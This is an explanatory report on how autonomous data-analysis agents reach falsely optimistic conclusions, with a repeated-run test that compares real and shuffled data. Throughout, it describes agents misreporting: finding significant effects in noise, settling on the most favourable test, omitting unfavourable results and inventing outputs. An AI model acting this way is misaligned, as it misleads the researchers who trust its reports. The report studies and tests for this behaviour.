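# False optimism in autonomous data-analysis agents: effects found in noise, reliance on incidental input features, and selective reporting

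## What does a data-analysis agent do, and when is its conclusion too optimistic?

A data-analysis agent is an AI system that takes a dataset and a question, plans an analysis, writes and runs the code, and reports a conclusion without step-by-step human direction. It typically consists of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, connected to a computer where it can open files and run commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both work this way. Their first users were mostly software engineers, but researchers soon began using them for statistical analysis, which also involves writing code.

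A data-analysis agent sometimes reaches a conclusion more positive than the data, and the full set of analyses tried, can support. This report calls that false optimism. The term follows *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026), which warns of "falsely optimistic conclusions that are difficult for users to detect". Human analysts are prone to the same error, and most of the statistical ideas needed to understand it predate AI agents by decades.

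Researchers already use these agents. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 20% of 1,260 quantitative social scientists surveyed in February and March 2026 used a coding agent more than once a week. Among economists, 39% did. The respondents had signed up for a study that offered access to Anthropic's own product, so the sample probably overrepresents people curious about such tools. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, cite an estimate that spending on AI coding applications reached $34 billion a year by September 2026, up from about $4.4 billion in 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that between 22% and 29% of 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, showed traces of coding agents by February 2026. The spending and GitHub figures cover software of every kind.

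### One run, from question to report

Rewolinski and colleagues asked an agent whether a lower student-teacher ratio goes with higher academic performance. According to R Documentation's *California Test Score Data*, the agent's dataset covers 420 Californian school districts in 14 columns, including enrolment, number of teachers, spending per student, the share of students still learning English, two measures of poverty, and average reading and maths scores.

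The agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, started in a folder containing the data, a description of the columns, a list of permitted software packages and a page of instructions. The instructions were to give a whole number between 0 (a strong no) and 100 (a strong yes), to explain it, and to answer no when statistical evidence of a relationship was lacking. The agent then worked alone. Each complete, independent execution is called a run.

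The agent first decides what to measure. The file has no column for the student-teacher ratio, so the agent divides enrolment by the number of teachers. It has no single measure of academic performance either, so the agent must use the reading and maths scores separately or average them. The agent then cleans the data. Some districts run schools up to sixth grade and others up to eighth, so it must decide whether to pool them, and whether to drop districts whose figures look odd. A human analyst would often check these choices with the person who asked the question or whoever compiled the file. An agent working alone chooses a plausible option and continues the analysis.

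Next the agent picks a model, usually a regression, which is a formula that estimates how scores change with the ratio while holding other columns, the control variables, constant. On this file, the estimate depends a good deal on the choice of controls. *Analysis of the Test Score Data Set*, part of an online econometrics textbook, runs five versions. With no controls, one extra student per teacher goes with a test score 2.28 points lower. Adding the share of English learners cuts that to 1.10 points, and three further combinations with the poverty measures give between 1.00 and 1.31. *An Application to Test Scores and the Student-Teacher Ratio* adds spending per student alongside the share of English learners, and the estimate drops to 0.29 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

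Which version is right depends on what the question means. Districts with fewer students per teacher tend to spend more per student (the correlation between the two columns is −0.62). A regression that holds spending constant compares districts that spend the same amount per student, some of which put more of it into teachers. That comparison suits a district reallocating its budget, but it poorly suits a state considering paying for extra teachers. The correlation also makes the estimate less precise.

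A person would normally step in here. *Assessing Studies Based on Multiple Regression* summarises a procedure for doing so from the econometricians James Stock and Mark Watson. The analyst uses economic theory and expert knowledge to sort possible controls into plausible and questionable ones, builds a base model from the plausible ones, and only then checks whether adding the questionable ones changes the estimate. This order matters because the analyst commits to a main model before seeing which version gives the pleasing answer.

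The agent then tests whether the estimate differs from zero by more than luck would explain, and it has a choice of formulas for this step too. With English learners as the only control, the ordinary formula gives a 95% confidence interval (roughly, a range of values compatible with the data) from −1.85 to −0.35, while a formula that allows for uneven scatter gives −1.95 to −0.25. Both intervals exclude zero, so the choice does not change the conclusion here, though it could in a closer case.

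Finally, the agent draws a conclusion from its results and writes the report. The conclusion seems to be the least stable stage. In a separate experiment on ten datasets, Rewolinski and colleagues repeated analyses under small changes to the input that should not matter, and had a second language model score how similar the outputs were at each stage. The choice of main variable varied least, the controls and the model varied more, and the conclusion varied most. In an autonomous run, no colleague reads a draft and checks whether the conclusion follows from the numbers before the report is finished.

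### p-values, repeated tests and forking paths

Even if the student-teacher ratio had nothing to do with test scores, the 420 districts would show some slope, because scores vary for many other reasons and that variation never cancels out exactly. Variation that would not recur in new data is called noise, and a real relationship is called signal. The p-value is the probability that noise alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming the analyst chose the analysis in advance. For the model that controls only for English learners, the p-value is 0.004.

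Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less. The American Statistical Association warns in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) that a p-value is not the probability that a hypothesis is true and does not measure how large or important an effect is.

The 5% threshold comes with a guarantee: where no effect exists, a valid test gives a significant result at most 5% of the time. The guarantee covers one analysis. Now take null data, meaning data from which someone has removed any relationship, for example by shuffling each column, so that "no effect" is the right answer by construction. Run 20 independent tests at the 5% level. Each has a 0.95 chance of coming out non-significant, and all 20 do so with probability 0.95^20, about 0.36. The chance of at least one significant result is therefore

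1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

If an analyst reports only the lucky test, with p = 0.03 for example, the result looks unlikely to have occurred by chance. But the full procedure had a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result by chance. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. Trying several analyses and reporting one because its p-value is low is called p-hacking.

Twenty regressions on one real file are not independent, since they share most of their data. Their results tend to move together, which usually lowers the chance of at least one false positive below 64%, though it stays above 5% unless all twenty amount to the same test. The simplest correction is to divide each test's threshold by 20, to 0.0025, which brings the overall chance back to just under 5%. This works only for someone who knows about all 20 tests and chose them beforehand. Gunsilius and colleagues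 found agents applying corrections like this to their own results, but the corrections did not restore the guarantee, because the set of tests they covered depended on the data.

Counting tests does not catch every problem. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, describe a researcher who runs only one test but would have run a different one had the data looked different. The data have therefore helped to pick the analysis path, which is the complete set of choices leading from data to conclusion (variables, exclusions, model, test). In their invented example, the theory is that Democrats do better on maths problems about health care and Republicans on problems about the military. A pattern found only among men would fit the theory because men may be more ideological, and one found only among women would fit because women may be more sensitive to context. Some reasonable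 analysis would support the theory for nearly any pattern in the data.

Gunsilius and colleagues make the same point about agents with a minimum-wage example. An agent looks at employment among teenagers and adults, sees a larger change for teenagers, and tests only the teenagers. If there is no effect in either group, and the groups are independent with equally precise estimates, testing whichever group shows the larger change gives a significant result with probability 1 − 0.95^2, or 9.75%. This is nearly double the nominal 5% rate, even though the agent ran only one test and reported it accurately.

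Gelman and Loken argue that anyone who relies on a p-value has to consider what the analyst would have done with different data, because a p-value is a claim about data that might have occurred. Faulting an analysis on these grounds can seem unfair, and they accept that it is somewhat paradoxical.

The same problem in prediction is called overfitting, which means fitting a model, or choosing a method, to the noise of one dataset, so that it performs worse on new data. A formula with as many adjustable terms as there are districts can match all 420 test scores exactly, including the variation due to luck, and then predict the next district's score badly. Analysts usually guard against this by splitting the data. They fit candidate models on a training set, compare them on a validation set, and measure the best one on a test set that played no part in any choice. Max Planck Institute for Intelligent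 Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* says that "anything goes" on the training set. An agent that reads its test-set score, adjusts the model and tries again has started fitting to the test set as well. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) attributes misleading p-values and overfitted test sets to the same cause, adaptivity, in which earlier results on the same data guide the next choice.

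### Where false optimism comes from

The plainest source of false optimism is reading an effect into noise. Rewolinski and colleagues shuffled the columns of a dataset on extramarital affairs and had the agent assess whether having children makes affairs less likely. In one run, the agent found affairs among 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of people with them. It obtained p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, neither close to statistically significant, but still scored the claim at 80 out of 100. The agent drew this wrong conclusion from correct numbers, without needing to search for a favorable result.

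An agent can also respond to incidental features, which are properties of the input that carry no evidence about the question. Column names are one example. Renaming the columns in the school file "feature1" and "feature2", and adjusting the descriptions to match, would not change the relationship between class size and scores. But language models have read a great deal about class sizes, so a familiar label may lead an agent to repeat a familiar answer. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes an extreme case from pilot runs, in which some agents recalled the published findings on a well-known dataset instead of analysing the file.

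An agent can find a statistically significant result in noise by running many tests or by choosing its analysis after seeing the data. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported significant results between 54% and 98% of the time, whereas a single analysis fixed in advance would do so about 5% of the time. Asking for a compelling finding more or less invites a search, so the rates for a neutral question could be different.

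A report can also mislead by leaving out results that went against its conclusion, even if every number in it is correct. For example, an agent analyzing the school data might try the model with spending per student, get p = 0.55, and report only the model without it, at p = 0.004. Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored, all the analyses they conducted and all the p-values they computed, because readers can't interpret a reported p-value without that information. Omission and search often occur together, but either can occur without the other. An agent that tries 20 tests and lists them all gives its reader the means to discount a lucky result. Hiding an unfavorable result can mislead the reader even when the effect is real.

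Coding errors are a separate problem from false optimism, which can remain even when the code is correct. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) tested six models on 40 statistical programming tasks. Letting the model run and revise its own code raised the success rate from 84% to 97%. It removed almost all the failures in which the script crashed or returned incomplete results, but only about half of those in which the script ran and returned a wrong value. A wrong value can make an effect look smaller as easily as larger, and correcting the code fixes it.

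The two overlap somewhat in practice, because pressure towards a positive answer apparently produces bad analyses as well as selective ones. Bertran and colleagues used a separate AI system, an auditor, to check 4,946 runs from their transcripts and code. It rejected about a third as invalid, for faults such as invented outputs or an estimate of the wrong quantity. It rejected 23% of the runs with neutral instructions and more than half of those with instructions to look for support for the hypothesis.

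Honest disagreement is harder to separate from false optimism, because the individual analyses may be equally good. Two careful economists could disagree about whether to control for spending in the school data, and teams of human researchers often reach different conclusions from one dataset. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, deliberately produced such disagreements by giving agents opposing beliefs about the question. Of the 160 reports, 86% passed an AI review for major methodological errors. Experts reviewed a sample of 40, and a majority of reviewers found no major error in 78% of them, although the experts agreed with one another only weakly.

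Even a sound analysis can reflect false optimism rather than ordinary disagreement, depending on whether the agent would still have chosen to report it if the result had gone the other way. A missing analysis is not enough to settle that question. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which used AI to re-examine published papers, found five whose explicit claims of robustness did not hold up in the replication data. It does not infer selective reporting even in those cases, because authors may have had good reasons they did not write down, or may have changed an analysis during review.

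### What agents change about an old problem

Each further analysis used to take a person hours or days, which put some limit on how many they tried. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, each run fitted 100 candidate models and selected one to report, taking about 15 minutes and costing about $1.68. *ACORN* (2026), a proposal for reporting norms in AI-assisted research, points out that this speed gives researchers more freedom to choose among analyses and less time to oversee them.

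Rewolinski and colleagues note that an agent may clean the data unreasonably or overlook an important control and still produce a polished, defensible-looking report. With human work, a sloppy write-up sometimes revealed a sloppy analysis. Publishing the code only partly solves this, because the final script reproduces the reported model but may contain no trace of the others the agent tried. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

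Agents make the problem easier to study in one respect. As Gunsilius and colleagues emphasise, a researcher can clear an agent's memory and have it repeat the analysis on slightly different data, as many times as the budget allows, and so observe what it would have done had the data come out differently. This isn't possible with a human analyst, whose memory can't be cleared.

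## How can a tester tell whether an agent's "yes" rests on the data?

A tester can also rerun an agent on a file where the right answer is certainly no. Rewolinski and colleagues run an agent many times on the real data and many times on scrambled copies, then compare the two sets of answers. If the sets look alike, a yes on the real data means little, because the agent answers much the same way when there is nothing to find.

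### Two hundred runs for one question

The test needs a dataset and a yes-or-no question. The agent answers on the 0-to-100 scale from the school example. A plain yes or no would also work, but it would not distinguish a firm yes from a marginal one.

The testers make null data by shuffling each column separately. One row of the school file might then combine one district's enrolment with a second district's teachers and a third district's reading score. Each column keeps its average and spread.

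The testers also make five small changes that should not alter a competent analyst's conclusion. Three affect the columns: they add irrelevant ones, replace the column names with generic labels, or swap the existing names while leaving the values and descriptions alone. The other two open the question with a confident statement that the answer is yes or that it is no, though Rewolinski and colleagues concede that a leading statement might sway a human analyst too. The agent completes 20 runs per change on real data and 20 on null data, for a total of 100 runs on each.

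The small changes come from a framework for data science that Bin Yu, one of the paper's authors, developed with Karl Kumbier. Under this framework, a conclusion deserves trust only if it holds up under reasonable changes in how someone poses the problem, cleans the data and picks a model. But an agent could give the same wrong answer every time, so the test also uses null data to catch an agent that says yes whatever the file contains.

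### The Yes check and the Overlap check

The Yes check tests whether the agent's average score on the real data is above 50. A second batch of 100 runs would give a slightly different average, so the testers use the bootstrap to estimate how much the average might vary. They draw 100 scores at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and average them. They do this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of those averages at or below 50, with a small correction so that it is never exactly zero. The answers pass if the p-value is below 0.05.

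Rewolinski and colleagues tested the bootstrap by shifting each dataset's scores to average 50 and then drawing 1,000 new samples per dataset. A well-calibrated test would pass 5% of these samples by chance, and theirs passed 4.3%. It passed 12.2% on a dataset about tooth loss in primates, but the agent's real average there was 94, too far above 50 for the higher false-positive rate to matter.

The Overlap check compares the scores on real data with the scores on null data. The testers smooth each set of 100 scores into a curve with a total area of 1, so that a tall stretch of curve marks scores the agent gave often. They then measure the area that lies under both curves:

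OVL = ∫ min(f_alt(x), f_null(x)) dx

Here f_alt is the curve for real data, f_null is the curve for null data, and the integral runs from 0 to 100. An overlap of 0 means the agent never gave similar scores to real and null data, and an overlap of 1 means the two curves are identical. The answers pass if the overlap is below 0.2, a cut-off that users can change.

The overlap also determines how well a reader can tell real runs from null runs by their scores. If a score is equally likely to come from either kind of run, the best possible guesser who has seen both curves identifies the kind correctly with probability 1 − OVL/2. That is 50%, or chance, at an overlap of 1, and 90% at the cut-off of 0.2.

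If the answers pass both checks, the agent gives a stable yes that it does not give on noise. If they pass only the Yes check, the agent leans towards yes but often scores shuffled data similarly, so something other than the data may be producing the yes. Answers that pass neither check do not support a yes.

The remaining case is a pass on the Overlap check alone, where the agent has reacted to something in the real file but its answers don't average to a yes. Rewolinski and colleagues interpret this as a positive signal too weak for a yes, but it could also be a negative signal, because the overlap doesn't show which file type scored higher. If the data strongly contradicted a claim, an agent might score the real file near 0 and the null files around 30, and the result would fall in the same category.

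### Data with a known amount of signal

To find out whether the checks respond to signal, Rewolinski and colleagues needed data in which they knew how much signal there was. They fitted a regression to each dataset, treated its predictions as pure signal, and added random noise to make a new outcome column. The amount of noise determines what share of the outcome's variance the signal explains. For a share s, the noise needs a standard deviation of

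σ = √( Var(signal) × (1 − s) / s )

The testers ran the agent 25 times on each dataset at signal shares of 0%, 1% and 10% of the total variance. The noise has nine times the variance of the signal at 10% and 99 times at 1%.

With no signal, the answers failed both checks on all 11 datasets. That is reassuring, but 11 is a small sample. If the checks wrongly passed 24% of such datasets, a tester would still see no wrong passes in 11 about one time in 20. As the signal grew, the scores generally rose and the overlap with null data generally fell. Rewolinski and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the agent's instability. At intermediate signal strengths, some answers passed only the Overlap check.

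On two datasets, the agent correctly lowered its scores as the signal grew. The question for one was whether having children reduces affairs, and for the other whether a simplified page layout speeds up reading. In both datasets the relationship is the opposite of the one asked about, so a stronger signal is stronger evidence that the answer is no.

### Eleven real datasets

The real datasets come from *BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 12 datasets and research questions taken from published studies and statistics textbooks. Rewolinski and colleagues dropped one because its question, how many fish visitors catch per hour, has no yes-or-no answer. They ran GPT-5.2-Codex at its "high" reasoning setting on the other 11.

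| Question | Null data: mean (SD) | Real data: mean (SD) | p, Yes check | Overlap | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an instructor's beauty affect student ratings? | 7.2 (5.7) | 69.9 (3.5) | 0.0001 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth in life than other primates? | 26.5 (16.5) | 93.9 (6.6) | 0.0001 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 23.2 (5.4) | 64.3 (9.8) | 0.0001 | 0.05 | Both |
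| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 (10.9) | 70.0 (6.7) | 0.0001 | 0.07 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 (5.8) | 53.5 (16.4) | 0.023 | 0.10 | Both |
| Does a lower student-teacher ratio go with higher performance? | 17.3 (11.1) | 55.8 (19.9) | 0.002 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location affect contests between capuchin monkeys? | 24.5 (4.4) | 29.9 (5.1) | 1.00 | 0.54 | Neither |
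| Do feminine names make people prepare less for hurricanes? | 21.1 (4.7) | 27.6 (9.0) | 1.00 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help people with dyslexia read faster? | 24.6 (5.3) | 21.4 (10.4) | 1.00 | 0.68 | Neither |
| Does having children reduce affairs? | 30.5 (19.1) | 20.5 (14.8) | 1.00 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Does children's copying of others vary with culture and age? | 31.9 (19.7) | 34.5 (16.6) | 1.00 | 0.84 | Neither |

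SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around their mean. On null data, an agent that followed its instructions perfectly would score close to 0. GPT-5.2-Codex averaged close to 0 only on the teaching data. Its other averages on null data were between 17 and 32, and in some null runs it said yes outright.

Rewolinski and colleagues summarise the table as showing that a yes is not well supported in 6 of the 11 datasets. This is not a 55% error rate, because in the five datasets that failed both checks, the agent's average lay between 20 and 35. Its usual answer there was already no, which was consistent with the checks. Class sizes was the only dataset where the agent leaned towards a yes and the checks cast doubt on it.

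The summary's main warning is for people who run an agent only once, since a single run could produce a yes on any of the 11 datasets. The means and standard deviations limit how often that can have happened. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, gives the largest share of scores that can lie a given distance above the mean. At most 6% of runs can have scored above 50 on capuchin monkeys, 12% on reading, 14% on hurricanes and 20% on affairs. For children's copying the limit is 53%, which is too high to be informative. So on most of these datasets, a single run would usually have given a no, but occasionally a misleading yes.

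Another reason the table can't give an error rate is that there is no answer key. Gu and colleagues had 11 experienced analysts work through the datasets and judge which decisions were justifiable, such as which control variables to include. The benchmark therefore records defensible ways to analyse each question, but not whether the correct answer is yes or no. A few of the questions would be hard to answer with a single yes or no anyway. For example, an agent might find that sex affects nut-cracking but age and help do not, and it would then have to report all three findings as one number.

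### Mortgages and class sizes

The two marginal results depended heavily on details of the checks. The agent averaged 53.5 on mortgages and 55.8 on class sizes, both barely a yes, but mortgages passed the Overlap check and class sizes did not.

The agent's average score rose by 24 points between null and real data on mortgages and by 39 on class sizes, so by this measure it distinguished real data from noise less clearly on mortgages. Class sizes still failed because their scores were more scattered, which put more of the real runs among the null scores. But scatter doesn't fully explain the result. Two bell curves with the means and standard deviations in the table would overlap by about 0.24 for mortgages and 0.20 for class sizes, the reverse of the measured order. The measured overlaps must reflect where the scores clustered, which a mean and a standard deviation can't show.

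The difference is also smaller than the labels "passed" and "failed" suggest. A guesser telling real runs from null runs would be right 95% of the time on mortgages and 86% on class sizes. Mortgages, whose overlap was 0.102, would have failed with a cut-off of 0.1 instead of 0.2, and class sizes would have passed with a cut-off of 0.3.

The Yes check is sensitive to the number of runs. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of that number gives the standard error, roughly how far the average would move from one batch of runs to the next. For mortgages:

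16.44 / √100 = 1.64, and (53.46 − 50) / 1.64 ≈ 2.1

The average therefore lies 2.1 standard errors above 50, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.018, close to the bootstrap's 0.023. Now suppose the testers had stopped after 25 runs and found the same average and spread:

16.44 / √25 = 3.29, and (53.46 − 50) / 3.29 ≈ 1.05

The p-value would be about 0.15, so mortgages would have failed. With this average and spread, the result would become significant at about 62 runs. Class sizes would also have failed at 25 runs, with a p-value of about 0.07, and would need about 32 runs.

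Even after 100 runs, the mortgage result is fairly uncertain. If the agent's long-run average is 53.46, a new batch of 100 runs would pass the Yes check only about two times in three. A new batch on class sizes, the dataset on which the agent supposedly did worse, would pass nine times in ten.

To find out how many runs are needed, Rewolinski and colleagues drew smaller samples from their 100 real-data runs, repeated both checks, and counted how often the classification matched the one from all 100. For 8 of the 11 datasets, 5 to 10 runs gave a match more than 95% of the time. The red-card data needed about 15. The class-size data matched less than half the time until about 50 runs, and the mortgage data did not match reliably until about 100. That last figure is probably too low, since a sample of all 100 runs necessarily matches the full set.

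Very small batches can mislead in the other direction. If an agent scores 60, 65 and 70, every average the bootstrap can draw from those scores is above 50, so the p-value comes out at about 0.0001 from only three runs. Rewolinski and colleagues found that this false confidence fades by 5 to 10 runs, so adding runs can make a result look less significant before it looks more significant.

### More runs do not add data

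The mortgage data passed the test with 100 runs but would have failed with 25. With 400 runs and the same average and spread, the p-value would be about 0.00001, even though the file would contain no more mortgage applications.

In *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, White, Rassweiler and colleagues point out that a modeller can reach almost any p-value by choosing the number of runs. In a rocky reef study they describe, modellers ran 8,000 simulations to compare three assumptions about how lobsters feed. The differences were overwhelmingly significant, but the modellers ignored the test and concluded from a visual comparison that the choice of assumption mattered little. White and colleagues recommend reporting the size of a difference and deciding beforehand how large it must be to matter.

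The objection applies only partly to the Yes check. Extra runs cannot turn a no into a yes. On the hurricane data, where the average was 28, they would only push the p-value closer to 1. They do show which side of 50 the agent's long-run average falls on, which a tester may reasonably want to know. But given enough runs, a long-run average of 50.5 would also pass. Testers could solve this by setting a minimum average in advance. If they had required 60, for example, four datasets would have passed the Yes check, and mortgages and class sizes would have failed.

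A tester still has to decide when to stop adding runs. In *When is Enough Enough?*, Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026) propose a rule for simulations. After each new run, the tester recalculates the variance relative to the mean, and stops once it has changed by less than a set threshold for a set number of runs in a row. They accept that the threshold is arbitrary, like the 0.05 cutoff for p-values. They also suggest doing at least 30 runs before applying the rule, though most of the 11 datasets needed fewer for a stable classification. Rewolinski and colleagues leave early stopping to future work.

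All 100 runs on real data use the same rows, a more basic limit that no stopping rule can fix. If the 420 school districts happened to show a relationship by chance, every run would encounter the same pattern, and agreement between runs would not expose it as luck. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore draw random subsamples of the rows. On each subsample, they run the agent's original code to see how favourable the result looks, and they rerun the agent from scratch to see whether it picks the same analysis. If it picks that analysis twice as often on subsamples where the result looks at least as good as the original as it does across all subsamples, they double the p-value, so 0.03 becomes 0.06. This corrects for an analysis chosen because of its result. The Yes and Overlap checks cannot make that correction because they use only the agent's final score.

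### Asking an agent instead

Two hundred runs per question would also cost about $336, at the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues reported for a different agent. Having a second agent read one finished analysis and judge how stable it is would be far cheaper.

Rewolinski and colleagues tried this with a fresh instance of GPT-5.2-Codex, which could read the data, code and conclusion but could not run its own analysis. It had to predict how many of 100 repeats, each with slightly different reasonable decisions, would score higher than the run it was reading. They then compared each prediction with the share of other runs that had scored higher.

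The reviewer's predictions were poor. Their rank correlation with the actual shares was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on null data, where 1 would mean the reviewer put the runs in exactly the right order and 0 that its order was unrelated to the right one. Most predictions fell between 30 and 70, even for runs with clearly unusual scores. A reviewer needs to catch cases like the run that scored 80 on shuffled affairs data. The average there was 30, so almost any repeat would have scored lower, and a good prediction would have been close to 0.

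The comparison is slightly unfair to the reviewer because its task involved hypothetical repeats with different analytical decisions, whereas the testers' actual repeats started with different column names, extra columns or leading statements. This may explain some of the mismatch, but not why the reviewer did worse on null data, where a false yes does the most harm.

### What shuffling leaves untested

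Shuffling every column makes an easy test for the agent because it destroys all the relationships in the file, including the one in question. Real files usually contain other relationships even when the answer to the question is no. In the school data, poverty would still be associated with low scores if class size made no difference.

Shuffled data can also look broken. To get a student-teacher ratio from the shuffled school file, an agent may divide a large district's enrolment by a small district's number of teachers. It might then answer no because the ratios are absurd, without properly testing the relationship. In their simulations, Gunsilius and colleagues often noticed agents reacting to unusual features of the data, so this is a realistic worry.

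The simulations with no signal provide a partial answer. The testers replaced only the outcome column with noise and left the relationships among the other columns intact, and the answers still failed both checks every time. But a pure-noise outcome is unrelated to every other column. A harder null dataset would keep the link between poverty and test scores and remove only the effect of class size. Rewolinski and colleagues suggest null data with realistic relationships among the columns for future work.

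They tried one stricter comparison, replacing the shuffled data with data in which the explanatory variable accounts for 1% of the variance in the outcome. They reasoned that a school may want to know whether smaller classes help enough to justify the cost of hiring. Under this comparison, the mortgage and red card datasets no longer passed both checks. On both, the agent's average was above 50 even when the effect was that small, so a yes on the real data could not show that the effect was larger.

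The agent wasn't necessarily wrong to say yes to a 1% effect. Its instructions tied the answer to statistical significance, which depends on the number of rows in the file as well as the size of the effect. An effect that explains 1% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.1, which is barely significant in a file of 420 rows, at about 2 standard errors from zero, but is about 10 standard errors from zero in a file of 10,000 rows. A user who cares about the size of an effect has to ask about size in the question.

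Neither check can catch an error that the agent makes every time on real data. The most familiar example is confounding, in which a third factor influences both things under study and so creates a relationship between them. Suppose an agent analysing the school file always left out the share of English learners, which accounts for about half of the apparent effect of class size. It would find a large effect in every run, and the effect would vanish from the shuffled copies because shuffling removes confounded relationships too. The answers would pass both checks, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from them that smaller classes cause the whole difference.

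The mortgage data come close to a real example. In *Model Uncertainty and Robustness*, Young and Holsteen (2017) used data on gender and mortgage lending to show how a result can depend on the choice of model. In *Boba* (2020), Liu, Kale and colleagues rebuilt that analysis with eight optional control variables, which gives 2^8 = 256 versions. The estimated effect of being female varied widely, with conflicting implications, and depended heavily on whether the model controlled for race and marital status. They also noted that Young and Holsteen had used linear regression, although logistic regression would better fit an outcome with only two values, approved or not.

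The agent's yes on mortgages passed both checks even though human analysts had already found the underlying estimate fragile. The two findings are compatible because the testers varied names, extra columns and leading statements but never told the agent to change its control variables. The agent's wide scatter on this question may have been a sign of the problem. The agent and the human analysis agree better on hurricanes, where the agent's average answer was a clear no. *Boba* covers 1,728 versions of a closely related question, whether hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, and only 3 gave estimates outside the range that would be typical if names had no effect.

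Rewolinski and colleagues also raise the problem that these datasets are well known and may have been in the model's training data. The Overlap check offers some protection. An agent that only recited a published finding would recite it for the shuffled file too, since the question and most of the names are the same, and the two sets of scores would overlap. The check protects less against an agent that uses a remembered finding to settle a close call, because close calls arise more often on real data than on data with every relationship removed.

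They also tested mainly one agent, with one way of making null data. The pattern of five, one and five therefore describes GPT-5.2-Codex under a prompt that told it to answer no when statistical evidence was lacking. By November 2026 Gunsilius and colleagues were testing GPT-6.1-Sol, and they caution that findings about particular agents' behavior tend to go out of date quickly.

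## Why do agents sometimes report effects in data that contain none?

On shuffled data, GPT-5.2-Codex usually gave the right answer, with an average score well below 50 on every dataset. The failures were the runs in which it gave a score of 60, 70 or 80 to a relationship that could not exist.

Rewolinski and colleagues plot the scores as smoothed curves and don't count the null runs above 50, but the means and standard deviations limit how many there can be. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 8% of null runs can have reached 50 on six of the eleven datasets, and at most about 10% on class sizes. The limit rises to 24% on nut-cracking, 33% on tooth loss, 49% on affairs and 54% on children's copying, where the scores were more scattered or the average was higher. The true shares could be far lower. The paper reproduces four false yeses, one from each of these last four datasets.

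The paper attributes the vast majority of yes answers on null data to the agent either misreading a test or trying several and settling on the most favourable. It doesn't count the two errors separately.

### Misreading the test

The affairs run ended at 80 despite p-values of 0.78 and 0.87. The gap between people with and without children amounted to about five of the 430 parents, and a gap at least this wide would appear in 78% of samples even if having children made no difference. The p-value of 0.87 came from a regression that held age, religiousness, marital satisfaction and other columns constant. The agent still wrote that the data provided evidence of fewer affairs among parents.

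Rewolinski and colleagues think the agent mistook a high p-value for high significance. The transcript is also consistent with the agent relying on the sign of the estimate and giving the p-value almost no weight. The agent explained its 80 as a balance of the effect's direction and significance, and the direction matched the question. Rerunning the agent on data with the sign reversed and the p-value unchanged would help distinguish these explanations.

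The tooth-loss run, which ended at 60, is odder. In the shuffled file, humans had lost 5.4% of their teeth, chimpanzees 6.5%, baboons 5.2% and orangutans 4.4%. None of the three comparisons with humans was significant. The comparison with chimpanzees came closest, with a p-value of 0.078, and it went against the claim that humans lose more. The agent had been instructed to answer no in this situation, but it still concluded that humans tend to lose more teeth, while conceding that some comparisons lacked strong support.

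### Settling on the most favourable test

The copying data cover 629 children aged 4 to 14 at eight sites around the world. Each child could follow a majority of demonstrators, follow a single dissenter, or do something nobody had demonstrated. The question was whether children's reliance on others and their preference for the majority vary with culture and age.

The agent fitted two regressions to a shuffled copy of the data, one for whether a child copied anyone and one for whether a copier followed the majority. Age had no significant effect in either (p about 0.50 and 0.76), and the sites did not differ significantly in the first. In the second, several sites did differ significantly, and the smallest p-value was about 0.006. The agent called this strong evidence of cultural variation and answered 70.

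Whether 0.006 is impressive depends on how many tests the agent ran. A regression with eight sites compares seven of them with the remaining one, the reference site. The correction that divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests can equally well multiply the p-value by it. Counting only the seven site comparisons in the second regression gives

0.006 × 7 = 0.042,

which is still significant. But each regression also tested age, and there were two regressions, so the agent had looked at 2 × (7 + 1) = 16 p-values:

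0.006 × 16 = 0.096,

which is not. Sixteen is the better count, because a low p-value in any of those places would have answered part of the question and could have supported the same qualified yes. Even 16 may be too few, since the choice of reference site was arbitrary and eight sites form 28 pairs.

All seven comparisons share the same reference site, so the fact that several sites differed from it is weaker evidence than it seems. If children at the reference site happened to follow the majority unusually often or rarely, many comparisons would look significant at once. The standard remedy is a joint test, which gives a single p-value for whether the sites differ at all, but the agent doesn't mention one in its explanation.

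The nut-cracking run followed the same pattern. The agent began with a Poisson model, a standard choice for counts, but the data varied far more than that model allows, so it switched to one that accommodates the extra variation. The switch was sound, because the Poisson model would have made the p-values too small. In the new model, males cracked nuts at half the rate of females (p = 0.012), while age and help had no significant effect. In an ordinary regression, none of the three effects was significant. The agent answered 60, a "weak yes". The p-value for the sex difference rises to 0.036 when corrected for the three effects tested in one model, and to 0.072 when corrected for the six tested in both.

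Both questions asked about several effects at once, which made a false positive more likely. An agent that runs one independent test at the 5% level for each of three nonexistent effects has a 14% chance of getting at least one significant result. Both reports included the unfavourable results, but someone who saw only the score would have missed them.

### What newer agents find in noise

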